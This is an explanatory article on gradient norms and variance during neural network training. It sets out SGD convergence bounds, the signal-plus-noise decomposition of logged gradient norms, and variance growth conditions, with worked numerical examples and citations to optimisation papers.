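# Do gradients shrink as a neural network trains? Theory and measurements of gradient size and variance

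## What gradient magnitude and gradient variance are, and why they might be expected to fall

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In an image classifier, the weights determine how it turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for each possible label. The loss measures how far the output is from the right answer on a training example, and training tries to lower the average loss over the training set. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A short step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Training repeats such steps many thousands of times, and the gradient's length changes along the way, as does how much the gradient varies from one random sample of the data to another. Many researchers expect both to decline as the network approaches a good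 setting of its weights.

Computing the exact gradient of the average loss takes a pass through every training example. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2018), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, show how wasteful that can be with a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one: each exact step costs ten times as much and is no better. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) works from a random sample instead. At each step the algorithm draws B training examples (the batch, or minibatch), averages their gradients into an estimate g, and updates the weights w by the rule

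w ← w − ηg

where η is the learning rate, or step size. An epoch is one pass's worth of examples: with 50,000 training images and a batch of 256, it takes about 195 steps.

### Where the expectation comes from

The gradient of a smooth loss is zero at a minimum, because otherwise a small enough step against the gradient would lower the loss further. The gradient must also be small near the minimum, because the slope of a smooth function changes continuously. For example, if a single weight w has loss ½hw², where h is a positive constant, the gradient is hw, so halving the distance to the minimum at w = 0 halves the gradient. The gradient may not shrink if the loss is not smooth, as with |w|, whose slope keeps a size of 1 right up to the minimum.

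A small gradient does not prove that a minimum is near. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example x² − y². Its gradient is zero at the origin, but the origin is a saddle point, where the function increases along x and decreases along y. Any point with zero gradient is a stationary point, and convergence guarantees for neural networks typically concern stationary points, not minima.

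Experience with two small datasets, MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), reinforced the expectation that gradients shrink. These were for years the standard test problems for optimisation methods. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, recalls that minibatch gradients on them shrink during training, often nearly to zero. On larger datasets, with noisy labels and few passes over the data, Defazio does not expect gradients to reach zero even close to a minimum. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) still describes gradients as shrinking. It proposes a method for training on private data held by many separate parties, which caps each layer's gradients at the median size found in the local data, and it reports that these caps typically fall while "gradient magnitudes contract".

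To show that the noise also falls, the argument needs a further premise, which is that one setting of the weights minimises the loss of every training example at once. Researchers call this interpolation. Every example's gradient is zero at that setting, so the variance across examples is zero too. Without interpolation, the variance can persist. Bottou and colleagues use an illustration due to Bertsekas, in which each example's loss is a parabola and the lowest points of the parabolas are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Far to the left of that interval, every example's gradient pushes the weight to the right. Inside the interval, some push it left and others right, and progress slows. If each parabola has the form ½(w − m)², where m is its lowest point, the average gradient at w is w, which shrinks to zero as w approaches the minimum at 0, while the variance across examples stays at 1/3.

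In *Insights from Gradient Dynamics*, Yun (2025) says earlier theory suggests that gradient magnitude and variance both fall during training. But in *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning*, Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020) found that variance rose on some datasets.

### Four quantities

"The size of the gradient" and "the variance of the gradient" can each mean several things. In the table below, a norm is a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and a tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's slopes.

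| Quantity | What it measures | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient norm, ‖G‖ | Length of the gradient of the average loss over the training set | A pass through the whole training set with the weights frozen |
| Minibatch gradient norm, ‖g‖ | Length of the gradient averaged over one random batch | Nothing beyond an ordinary training step |
| Gradient variance across samples, V for single examples | Mean squared distance between one example's gradient and G | Gradients of many examples with the weights frozen |
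| Spread of entries | Standard deviation of the numbers inside one gradient tensor | A single gradient |

The weights are frozen in the third row to isolate sampling noise. During training the weights move at every step, so the scatter of a logged norm over a few hundred steps also reflects real change in the network. V adds up the variances of all the coordinates, one per weight. Faghri and colleagues average them instead, which gives far smaller numbers. With a million weights, for example, a total variance of 1 becomes an average of one millionth. They also use a normalised variance, which compares noise with signal by dividing each coordinate's variance by its mean squared gradient. When both are computed from the same batches, this ratio runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise).

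The spread of entries is the easiest of the four to misread because it is also a standard deviation, but it is computed within a single gradient, without resampling. Suppose every training example produces the same two-entry gradient, (3, −3). The entries differ, so their spread is large, but the variance across samples is zero. If half the examples instead produce (1, 1) and the other half (−1, −1), the spread within each gradient is zero, while the variance across samples is 2. Yun tracks the spread of entries, both per layer and over all the network's weight tensors joined into one vector.

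That statistic is closer to a norm than to a measure of sampling noise. For a gradient g with n entries, the squared norm equals n times the sum of the entries' squared mean and squared standard deviation. In a large network, positive and negative entries usually almost cancel, so their mean is tiny and their standard deviation is roughly ‖g‖/√n. For example, if a minibatch gradient over a million weights has length 1, the standard deviation of its entries is about 0.001. If Yun's statistic falls, the minibatch gradient has probably become shorter, but V may have fallen, risen or stayed the same.

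Training logs usually contain the minibatch norm. Engineers often clip gradients, which means scaling down any gradient longer than a set limit, so they have to compute the length anyway. The standard clipping function in the software library PyTorch, *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_*, treats the gradients of all the weights as one vector and returns its length. In a recent public example, *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.6 billion weights for 80,957 steps with a clipping limit of 1. The norm before clipping had a median of 0.129 and a maximum of 7.06, at step 247. These numbers are useful for spotting trouble, but they don't measure ‖G‖.

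### Signal plus noise in a logged norm

A short calculation relates the logged norm to the full-batch gradient and the variance. Write the gradient of example i as G + eᵢ, where eᵢ is that example's deviation from the average. Over a random draw the deviations average to zero, and their mean squared length is V. The minibatch gradient is then g = G + e, where e is the mean of B independent deviations. Expanding the square gives

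‖g‖² = ‖G‖² + 2⟨G, e⟩ + ‖e‖²

where ⟨G, e⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. On average over random batches the middle term vanishes, because e averages to zero while G is fixed. In the last term, the products between different examples' deviations also average to zero, since the draws are independent. What remains is B copies of V divided by B². Hence, with E for the average over batches,

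E‖g‖² = ‖G‖² + V/B.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) state the same identity in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. They note that the factor 1/B becomes roughly 1/B − 1/D, for a training set of D examples, when examples are drawn without replacement. Most training code does this within each epoch. With B = 256 and D = 50,000, the correction reduces the noise term by about half a per cent.

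If the full-batch gradient has length 0.2, the per-example variance V is 256 and the batch size is 256, the signal contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the mean squared norm and the noise contributes 256/256 = 1. The total is 1.04, and its square root, the typical logged value, is about 1.02. The table shows how that value changes when one of these quantities changes.

| Change | ‖G‖² | V/B | Root-mean-square logged norm |
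|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.04 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Full-batch gradient halves | 0.01 | 1 | 1.005 |
| Full-batch gradient reaches zero | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Per-example variance doubles | 0.04 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Batch grows to 25,600 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

If the network reached a stationary point exactly, its logged norm would drop by 2 per cent, too little to notice among the step-to-step fluctuations. Doubling the variance raises the logged norm by 40 per cent, and someone who mistook it for the norm of the full-batch gradient would conclude that the network was moving away from a minimum. The logged norm comes close to the true value of 0.2 only with the very large batch.

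The ratio V/‖G‖² is the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues propose as a rough guide to the largest useful batch size. When the batch size equals the noise scale, signal and noise contribute equally to the mean squared norm. The example's noise scale, 256/0.04 = 6,400, is within the range measured for residual networks in 2018. On CIFAR-10, the noise scale was about 400 early in training and averaged about 2,000 over the run. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the corresponding figures were about 4,000 and 30,000. At a batch size of 256, a noise scale of 30,000 makes the noise term 117 times the signal term. Defazio similarly concluded in 2025 that, on newer, larger problems, noise and the overall scaling of the network's normalisation layers dominate the size of the minibatch gradient.

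Batch size also changes during some runs. Donaghy and colleagues doubled theirs for the last tenth of training, from about 4.7 million to 9.4 million tokens (word fragments) per step. Doubling the batch size halves V/B, so the logged gradient norm can fall at that point even if neither the network nor its loss has changed.

McCandlish and colleagues estimate both terms with little extra computation. When several processors share a batch, each computes the gradient of its own portion before they average the results, so the norm is available at two batch sizes. This gives two equations, which can be solved for V and ‖G‖². In the running example, a portion of 32 examples has a mean squared norm of 0.04 + 256/32 = 8.04, against 1.04 for the whole batch of 256. The difference of 7 gives V = 256, and substituting that back gives ‖G‖² = 0.04. Because ‖G‖² is a small difference between two much larger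 numbers, they average over many steps before relying on it.

The decomposition also assumes that V is finite. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, cite work suggesting that gradient noise in many applications may lack bounded variance. For a finite training set at fixed weights, V is always finite, but a few extreme examples can account for most of it, and an estimate from a few batches may then be far off.

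### Adding up the layers

A network's gradient consists of its layers' gradients laid end to end. Since a squared norm is a sum of squared entries, the squared layer norms add up to the squared global norm:

‖g‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + … + ‖g_L‖²

for a network of L layers. V splits across layers in the same way, so the signal-plus-noise formula holds for each layer separately.

Squaring gives layers with large gradients a disproportionate weight in the global norm. If nineteen layers have gradients of length 0.1 and a twentieth has a gradient of length 1, the global norm is √1.19, or about 1.09, and the twentieth layer accounts for 84 per cent of the squared total. Halving the other nineteen gradients lowers the global norm only to 1.02. *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* (2025) reports that gradient norms in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, vary more than tenfold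 between layers, so their contributions to the squared norm vary more than a hundredfold.

Donaghy and colleagues saw an extreme case in an earlier run of their language model. After about 2,000 steps, the gradient norm of the first block of layers climbed past 1,000, while the other 23 blocks trained normally. They traced the fault to the component that rounds weights to 8-bit numbers. In such a run, the global norm depends almost entirely on one block. Even if each of the other blocks had a gradient norm of 1, together they would raise the global norm only from 1,000 to about 1,000.01.

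### The networks, and change over time as against depth

Most of the detailed measurements come from convolutional networks, which slide small trainable filters across an image, applying the same few weights at every position. A residual network, or ResNet, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network to a standard spread; batch normalisation is the best known in image models. If a normalisation layer directly follows another layer, multiplying the earlier layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the network's output unchanged, and the earlier layer is called scale-invariant.

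Weight decay and the learning-rate schedule also matter. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step, in addition to the gradient update. The schedule changes the learning rate η during training. A common ImageNet schedule divides η by ten after 30, 60 and 80 epochs. Donaghy and colleagues instead raised η over the first 667 steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

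"Vanishing gradients" refers to gradients shrinking across a network's layers, not over the course of training. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, works from the output back towards the input and multiplies by another factor at each layer. If every factor is about 0.5, the signal shrinks to roughly a millionth of its size after twenty layers. If every factor is 1.5, it grows more than three thousandfold, and the gradient explodes. Either can happen at the first training step. Yun lists batch normalisation and residual connections among the remedies.

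A gradient can also be close to zero far from any minimum. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of tanh, an S-shaped function that many older networks applied inside each layer. At an input of 4 its slope is only 0.0013, so an optimiser trying to minimise it barely moves, although the function is much lower to the left. One detects this kind of failure by comparing layers at a single step, whereas the expectation that gradients shrink as training converges is about the same layer, or the whole network, at different steps.

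## What convergence theorems say about the size of the gradient

Convergence theorems for gradient methods concern the full-batch gradient, and their conclusions depend on the shape of the loss. If the loss is bowl-shaped, small enough full-batch steps never make the gradient larger. Neural networks have irregular losses, for which the standard theorem bounds only the average squared gradient over a run.

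Both results require a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes at a limited rate. Write f for the average loss over the training set and ∇f for its gradient. The condition is that

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ L‖u − w‖

for any two settings u and w of the weights, where L is the smoothness constant. For the one-weight loss ½hw², L equals h.

### Bowl-shaped losses

A loss is strongly convex if, for some constant μ > 0, it lies above each of its tangent planes by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. Such a loss has a single minimum, w*, and the gradient norm tracks the distance to it:

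μ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖ ≤ L‖w − w*‖.

The upper limit is the smoothness condition with u = w*, where the gradient is zero. The lower limit comes from adding two copies of the strong-convexity condition, one with the tangent plane at w and the other with the tangent plane at w*. Together they imply that the inner product of ∇f(w) with w − w* is at least μ‖w − w*‖². This inner product is at most ‖∇f(w)‖ ‖w − w*‖, so dividing by ‖w − w*‖ gives the lower limit.

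Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves that each step of full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size of at most 1/L reduces the distance from the weights to w* by at least a fixed factor. The gradient therefore shrinks geometrically. For example, the function f = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) has μ = 1 and L = 10. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w₁ by 0.9 and sets w₂ to zero, so after 44 steps the slope along w₁ is less than a hundredth of its starting value.

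On a convex loss the decline is also steady. Let G and G′ be the gradients before and after a full-batch step of size η. For smooth convex losses, the inner product of G′ − G with the change in the weights, −ηG, is at least ‖G′ − G‖²/L. Substituting this into the expansion of ‖G′‖² gives

‖G′‖² ≤ ‖G‖² − (2/(ηL) − 1)‖G′ − G‖².

If η is at most 2/L, the bracket is not negative, so the gradient's norm cannot grow. Many people who expect gradients to fall throughout training have this behaviour in mind, but it depends on convexity.

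Sampling noise can keep the gradient from shrinking to zero, even when the loss is a perfect bowl. Suppose the minibatch gradient equals the full-batch gradient on average and has variance at most s². Bottou and colleagues show that SGD with a constant step size η of at most 1/L reduces the expected excess loss geometrically, but only down to a level of at most ηLs²/(2μ). Near the minimum, the full-batch gradient shrinks while the noise stays the same size, until their effects on the loss balance. Since the squared gradient is at most 2L times the excess loss, the mean squared gradient at that level is at most ηL²s²/μ.

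The long-run size of the gradient can be calculated exactly for Bertsekas's parabolas, whose lowest points m are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With one example per step, the update is w ← (1 − η)w + ηm. The full-batch gradient is w, and its mean square settles at η/(3(2 − η)). For η = 0.1 that is 0.0175, about half the ceiling of 0.033, so the full-batch gradient has a typical size of 0.13 however long the run continues. A step of 0.01 lowers the typical size to 0.04 but takes about ten times as long to reach it.

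The floor disappears only if the step shrinks during the run. Bottou and colleagues describe a common strategy of keeping the step constant until progress stalls, then halving it. Each halving also halves the floor but doubles the number of steps needed to reach the new one, so the excess loss falls roughly as 1/k after k steps. *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Method Using Large Stepsize for Smooth Strongly Convex Minimization* (2026) still starts from this contrast between constant and decreasing steps. Shrinking the step too early can slow convergence. Bottou and colleagues cite a one-variable quadratic on which overestimating μ makes the steps so short that the weight is still more than 0.01 from the minimum after a billion steps.

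### A bound without convexity

Neural network losses are not convex, so proofs can no longer measure progress by the distance to a single minimum, but they can use the loss itself. If the loss has a lower bound f*, it can fall by at most its starting value minus f*, and every step taken where the gradient is large lowers the loss and leaves less room for it to fall.

Smoothness puts a ceiling on the loss after any move from w to w′:

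f(w′) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), w′ − w⟩ + (L/2)‖w′ − w‖².

The first two terms on the right follow the tangent plane, and the last is the most that curvature can add. An SGD step has w′ = w − ηg, where g is the minibatch gradient. Averaging over the random batch, with G for the full-batch gradient at w, turns the inner product into −η‖G‖², because g is unbiased. It also turns ‖g‖² into at most ‖G‖² + s². Hence

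E f(w′) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖G‖² + Lη²s²/2.

If η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least ½. Rearranging gives

(η/2)‖G‖² ≤ f(w) − E f(w′) + Lη²s²/2.

Now add up this inequality over T steps. The loss after each step cancels against the loss before the next, leaving only the starting loss f₀ minus the final loss, which is at most f₀ − f*. Dividing by ηT/2 gives the bound:

average of E‖G‖² over T steps ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηT) + Lηs².

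For example, let f₀ − f* = 2, L = 10, η = 0.01, s² = 1 and T = 10,000. The first term is 4/100 = 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.10. The average squared gradient is therefore at most 0.14, so a typical gradient norm, its square root, is at most about 0.37. Training for longer reduces only the first term, so the bound never falls below 0.10 with this step size. A batch four times as large would reduce s² to 0.25 and the second term to 0.025.

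*Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) used this argument to give SGD a convergence rate without convexity. It fixes the number of steps, T, in advance and uses a constant step size proportional to 1/√T, or 1/L if that is smaller. In the example, the best constant step size for 10,000 iterations is about 0.0063, and the bound on the squared gradient is 0.126. For a million iterations, both are a tenth as large. At this rate, halving the bound on the gradient norm takes sixteen times as many steps. *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World* (Khaled and Richtárik, 2020) describes the rate as optimal for general smooth losses and replaces the bounded variance assumption with a weaker one.

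Ghadimi and Lan's method outputs the weights from a randomly chosen iteration rather than the last one. With a constant step size, every iteration is equally likely to be chosen, so the expected squared gradient at the output equals the average in the bound. Ghadimi and Lan considered returning the iterate with the smallest gradient instead, but finding it would require a good estimate of the full-batch gradient at every step. The gradient at the randomly chosen iteration can still be large. By Markov's inequality, the chance that its square is at least ten times the bound (1.4 in the example) is at most one in ten. To reduce that risk, they run the method several times, estimate the gradient at each output from fresh samples, and keep the output with the smallest estimate.

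### Decreasing steps

The same addition works when the step size varies. With ηₖ for the size of step k, the result is

weighted average of E‖G‖² ≤ [2(f₀ − f*) + Ls² Σηₖ²] / Σηₖ,

where the weight of each iteration is its step size. The right-hand side tends to zero if the steps add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced these two conditions in 1951. Steps proportional to 1/k satisfy both, but they shrink so fast that the guarantee improves very slowly, as the running example shows.

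| Size of step k | Bound after 10,000 steps | Bound after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.014 |
| 0.1/√k | 0.25 | 0.027 |
| 0.1/k | 4.3 | 2.9 |

Steps proportional to 1/√k violate the second condition, since their squares add up to infinity, but the bound still tends to zero because the sum of the steps grows much faster than the sum of their squares. Weissmann derives a rate of log(K)/√K for the smallest expected squared gradient in K steps. The steps don't have to decrease if the length of the run is known in advance. Ghadimi and Lan note that steps growing as √k, scaled to the length of the run, attain a similar rate.

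A weighted average can tend to zero even if the gradient keeps returning to a large value, provided the returns become rare enough. Under the Robbins–Monro conditions, Bottou and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. To prove that it converges to zero, they also assume that the loss is twice differentiable and that the squared gradient norm is a smooth function of the weights.

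These results average over hypothetical repetitions of a training run, but an engineer has only one run. Almost-sure theorems apply to individual runs, except for a set of runs with probability zero. Sebbouh, Gower and Defazio (2020) show in *Almost sure convergence rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent and Stochastic Heavy Ball* that the lowest squared gradient norm seen in the first k steps falls at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√k. *Convergence Rate for the Last Iterate of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes* (2025) contains a similar result for the lowest value.

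*Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that the gradient norm at the current weights tends to zero almost surely. The theorem covers steps proportional to 1/√k, but it requires more of the loss, including that it be differentiable as many times as there are weights and that it grow without limit as the weights go to infinity in any direction. A network with a scale-invariant layer fails the growth condition unless the loss includes a penalty on large weights, because scaling up that layer's weights doesn't change the output. The theorem also gives no rate, so it doesn't predict how small the gradient should be after 90 epochs.

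### What the bound leaves open

Even if a network satisfied every assumption, its gradient could grow for most of a run. A function of one variable is enough to show this:

f(x) = x²/(1 + x²), with slope f′(x) = 2x/(1 + x²)².

The only minimum is at x = 0. At x = 3 the loss is 0.9 and the gradient is 0.06, while at x = 1 the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.5. Moving from 3 to 1 almost halves the loss but makes the gradient more than eight times as large. The curve is nearly flat far from the minimum, steepens on the way down, and flattens again only within about 0.58 of the minimum.

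This function is smooth, with L = 2, so the theorem applies to gradient descent with η = 0.5. Starting from x = 3, the loss falls at every step. The gradient rises at each of the first 32 steps, from 0.06 to 0.64, then drops to 0.017 over the next two. There is no sampling noise, so the bound on the sum of squared gradients is 2 × 0.9/0.5 = 3.6. The actual sum over the 35 points visited is about 1.8, so the run satisfies the bound even though the gradient grows for most of it.

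In the noisy example, the bound of 0.14 on the average squared gradient norm over 10,000 steps also allows the gradient to grow late in training. The squared norm could be 0.07 for the first 9,900 steps and 7 for the last 100, a tenfold increase in the norm.

Dutta, Bergou and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Non-Convex Convergence of SGD*, object that the classical result guarantees a small expected gradient at only one unidentified step, while practitioners keep the parameters from the last step. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for example, takes roughly 600,000 steps. They prove that, in a long enough run, points with a small expected gradient also occur in any chosen final fraction of the steps, and that nearly all the points in that fraction have a small expected gradient as the run grows longer. The required length grows with the inverse square of the fraction,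 so a guarantee for the last 5 per cent of steps takes about 400 times as many steps as one for the whole run. This limits what their result implies for a run of fixed length.

It is even harder to guarantee convergence for the very last step. Dutta and colleagues report a common view among optimisation researchers that plain SGD cannot achieve the classical rate at that step for non-convex losses. Even for convex losses, the last-step rate has only recently been nearly settled. *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how fast the loss at the last step approaches its minimum in a single run.

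The bound also does not predict the minibatch gradient norm in a training log, which can be mostly noise. Its derivation assumes that the variance is at most s², so it cannot show that the variance falls.

The bound on the total squared gradient norm also applies to each layer, because the total is the sum over layers, but it doesn't determine whether a given layer's gradient grows or shrinks. For example, if one layer's squared gradient norm falls from 0.10 to 0.02 while another's rises from 0.01 to 0.05, their sum falls from 0.11 to 0.07, even though the second layer's gradient norm has more than doubled.

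### Why theorists aim for stationary points

People train networks to lower the loss, but theorists often prove theorems about the gradient instead because finding the lowest loss is intractable in general. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) gives two standard arguments for this.

Computing the minimum loss, let alone finding weights that attain it, is NP-hard, even when the loss is a polynomial of degree four. One proof starts from the puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be made to add up to zero by choosing a plus or minus sign for each. This is possible for 3, 1 and 2, since 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, but not for 3, 1 and 1. No known algorithm solves every such puzzle efficiently. From any list, one can write down a polynomial of degree four whose lowest value is zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that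 could efficiently find the lowest value of every such polynomial would therefore solve every puzzle efficiently.

The other argument uses a function on a unit cube that is zero everywhere except inside one small sub-cube, where it dips to −0.01. If the function's slope never exceeds 1, the sub-cube can have sides of 0.02, which allows 50 positions along each axis. In ten dimensions there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, possible places for the dip, and networks have millions of dimensions. A method that only evaluates the function and its slopes at chosen points cannot detect the dip until one of those points falls inside it, so in the worst case it has to try every sub-cube. However, any point in the flat region has zero gradient and therefore already meets the stationarity criterion.

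Khaled and Richtárik define the goal as finding an ε-stationary point, where the expected squared gradient is at most ε². The number of steps in the SGD bound depends on L, the noise and the starting loss, with no separate factor for the number of weights. Fewer steps are needed partly because the stationary point can be anywhere. Danilova and colleagues cite a lower limit on the number of steps that grows exponentially with dimension if the method must find a small gradient within a prescribed distance of the origin.

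Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2r(f(w) − f*) for some r > 0, the gradient can be small only where the loss f(w) is close to its minimum f*. Strongly convex losses satisfy the inequality, and so do some non-convex ones. The function x²/(1 + x²) does not, because far from the origin its slope tends to zero while its value tends to 1, above its minimum of 0. Weissmann shows that when the inequality holds, SGD with suitably decreasing step sizes brings the expected loss to its global minimum at a rate of 1/k, where k is the number of steps.

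### What a non-zero gradient would refute

A measurement can show that a theorem's assumption fails or that a constant is wrong, though it cannot refute the theorem itself. Suppose the running example were a real network, and an experimenter measured the full-batch gradient at every step of many runs. A squared norm of 0.3 at one step would be consistent with the bound of 0.14, and so would a steady rise over the last thousand steps, because the bound applies to the average. But if the squared norm averaged 0.3 over all the steps and runs, it would exceed the bound, and one of the inputs would have to be wrong. For example, L might be above 10, the variance might be above 1, or the steps might not be plain SGD.

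These inputs are seldom known for a real network. L must hold at every pair of points the argument compares. Dutta and colleagues class networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, as non-smooth, so a finite L may not exist for them. Step sizes used in practice may also exceed 1/L, and then the derivation above doesn't apply.

Under a constant learning rate, the theorem's second term never vanishes, so the gradient can level off above zero without contradicting the theorem. Lowering the learning rate reduces the second term but raises the first. Suppose the running example ends with 2,000 steps at η = 0.0001, starting from a loss 0.1 above f*. The second term, from noise, is then only 0.001, but the first is 2 × 0.1/(0.0001 × 2,000) = 1. The squared gradient could average about 1 while the learning rate is at its lowest, because the weights barely move.

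If training adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, the theorem applies to the gradient of the sum. At a stationary point of the sum, the gradient of the loss alone is −λw, which is nonzero unless all the weights are zero. With λ = 0.0001 and a weight vector of norm 50, an experimenter who measured only the gradient of the loss would find a norm of 0.005 at an exactly stationary point.

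## What theory predicts about gradient variance

The bound for non-convex losses does not show whether the gradient variance falls. Other results address this, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about the data, the loss and the size of the model. Where the full-batch gradient is zero, the variance may also be zero, or it may level off above zero. The variance can also grow while the loss falls.

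### A least-squares example

Suppose a model multiplies an input a by a single weight w, and its loss on an example with label y is ½(aw − y)². Half the examples have a = 1 and half have a = 2. If the labels are consistent, one weight w* fits them all, so y = aw*. The gradient of one example's loss is a(aw − y) = a²d, where d = w − w*. This equals d for half the examples and 4d for the other half. The full-batch gradient is the mean, 2.5d. Every example's gradient differs from the mean by 1.5d, so the variance is 2.25d². The full-batch gradient and the variance are both zero at w*, where d = 0.

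If each label also has independent noise ε, with mean zero and variance 1, an example's gradient becomes a²d − aε. In a large training set, the noise averages out of the full-batch gradient, which is still 2.5d, but it adds the mean of a²ε² to the variance. Since a² averages 2.5, the variance is now 2.25d² + 2.5.

| Distance d | Full-batch gradient | Variance, consistent labels | Variance, noisy labels | Noise scale, noisy labels |
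|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 11.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 2.52 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.000225 | 2.50 | 4,000 |

With consistent labels, the noise scale (variance divided by squared gradient) is 0.36 at every distance d, so a researcher who tracked only this ratio would miss the ten-thousandfold fall in variance between d = 1 and d = 0.01. With noisy labels, the ratio grows without limit as d approaches zero, because the gradient shrinks to zero but the variance does not.

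*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) derives the same floor for regression with many weights and Gaussian inputs. If the label noise has variance σ² and the inputs have covariance matrix A, the noise covariance for a batch of B examples contains the term σ²A/B, whatever the weights' values. In the one-weight example, the mean of a² replaces A, and the term is 2.5 when B = 1.

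### Growth conditions

Theorists usually state their assumptions as ceilings on the mean squared length of the stochastic gradient g, which is the squared full-batch gradient ‖G‖² plus the variance. The bounded-variance assumption of the classical theorem is

E‖g‖² ≤ ‖G‖² + s².

The assumption caps the variance at the same value, s², for every w, so it does not predict a decline. It suits noise deliberately added to an exact gradient. Khaled and Richtárik argue that it is a poor model of the noise from sampling training examples, and the least-squares problem supports their argument. Even with consistent labels, the variance in that problem is 2.25d², which exceeds any fixed s² once w is far enough from w*.

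Bottou and colleagues use a looser condition, relaxed growth:

E‖g‖² ≤ β‖G‖² + γ.

Under this condition, the variance can grow with the full-batch gradient, and it can still be as large as γ at a stationary point. The noisy-label problem satisfies the condition exactly, with β = 1.36 and γ = 2.5.

Strong growth removes the constant:

E‖g‖² ≤ β‖G‖².

The variance is then at most (β − 1)‖G‖², so it is zero wherever the full-batch gradient is zero. The consistent-label problem satisfies strong growth with β = 1.36. A stricter version bounds every example's squared gradient norm instead of the average, which here requires β = 2.56 because the examples with a = 2 have gradients of 4d.

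Strong growth is a strict condition for a neural network because it requires every example's gradient to be zero at every stationary point of the training loss, including saddle points and poor local minima. It fails if two examples have nonzero gradients that cancel at such a point.

Khaled and Richtárik's own condition, expected smoothness, adds a term for the loss:

E‖g‖² ≤ 2α(f(w) − f*) + β‖G‖² + γ.

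Many researchers call it the ABC condition after its three constants, written here as Greek letters because B is the batch size. At a stationary point, it bounds the variance by 2α(f(w) − f*) + γ. A network stuck at a high loss may therefore have noisy gradients even though their average is zero.

For sampled training examples, the ABC condition follows from smoothness. Suppose each example's loss fᵢ has a smoothness constant of at most L₁ and a lowest value fᵢ*. A step of size 1/L₁ against that example's own gradient would lower its loss by at least ‖∇fᵢ‖²/(2L₁), and the loss cannot drop below fᵢ*. Hence ‖∇fᵢ(w)‖² is at most 2L₁(fᵢ(w) − fᵢ*). Averaging over the examples gives

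E‖∇fᵢ‖² ≤ 2L₁(f(w) − f*) + 2L₁(f* − average of fᵢ*).

The last term, γ, measures how far the examples are from sharing the same best weights, and it is zero under interpolation. In the noisy-label problem, each example could reach zero loss on its own, the best shared loss is 0.5, and L₁ is 4. This makes γ equal to 4, somewhat above the true floor of 2.5. Khaled and Richtárik extend the argument to many sampling schemes and therefore describe the condition as an inequality that holds automatically. The condition still requires a finite L₁, which ReLU networks may lack.

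The loss term is necessary because relaxed growth can fail with only two training examples, as Khaled and Richtárik prove. One such pair of losses, for w above 1, is w(1 + sin √w) and w(1 − sin √w). Both are smooth and non-negative, and their average is w, so the full-batch gradient is always 1. At w = (20π)², or about 3,948, the two gradients are roughly 32.4 and −30.4, and the variance is about 987. The peaks in variance grow in proportion to w, so no fixed β and γ can bound them. The ABC condition can, because the loss grows at the same rate.

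Alacaoglu, Malitsky and Wright (2025), in *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization*, return to a condition that Blum and Gladyshev used in 1954 and 1965:

E‖g‖² ≤ b‖w‖² + c.

If the loss is smooth and has a minimum, the ABC condition implies this one, because both the excess loss and the squared gradient grow at most as fast as the squared distance from the minimum. The reverse is not true. A simplified version of their counterexample has two weights, u and v, and the loss ¼(u − v)². The algorithm picks one weight at random, keeps only the gradient terms that contain it, and doubles them so that the estimate is correct on average. At u = v = 10 the loss and the full-batch gradient are both zero, yet each estimate has a squared length of 200. This noise comes from sampling weights rather than examples, and Alacaoglu and colleagues prove convergence under the condition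 only for convex problems. The condition constrains the variance very little, because its upper bound depends on where the weights are and not on the gradient or the loss.

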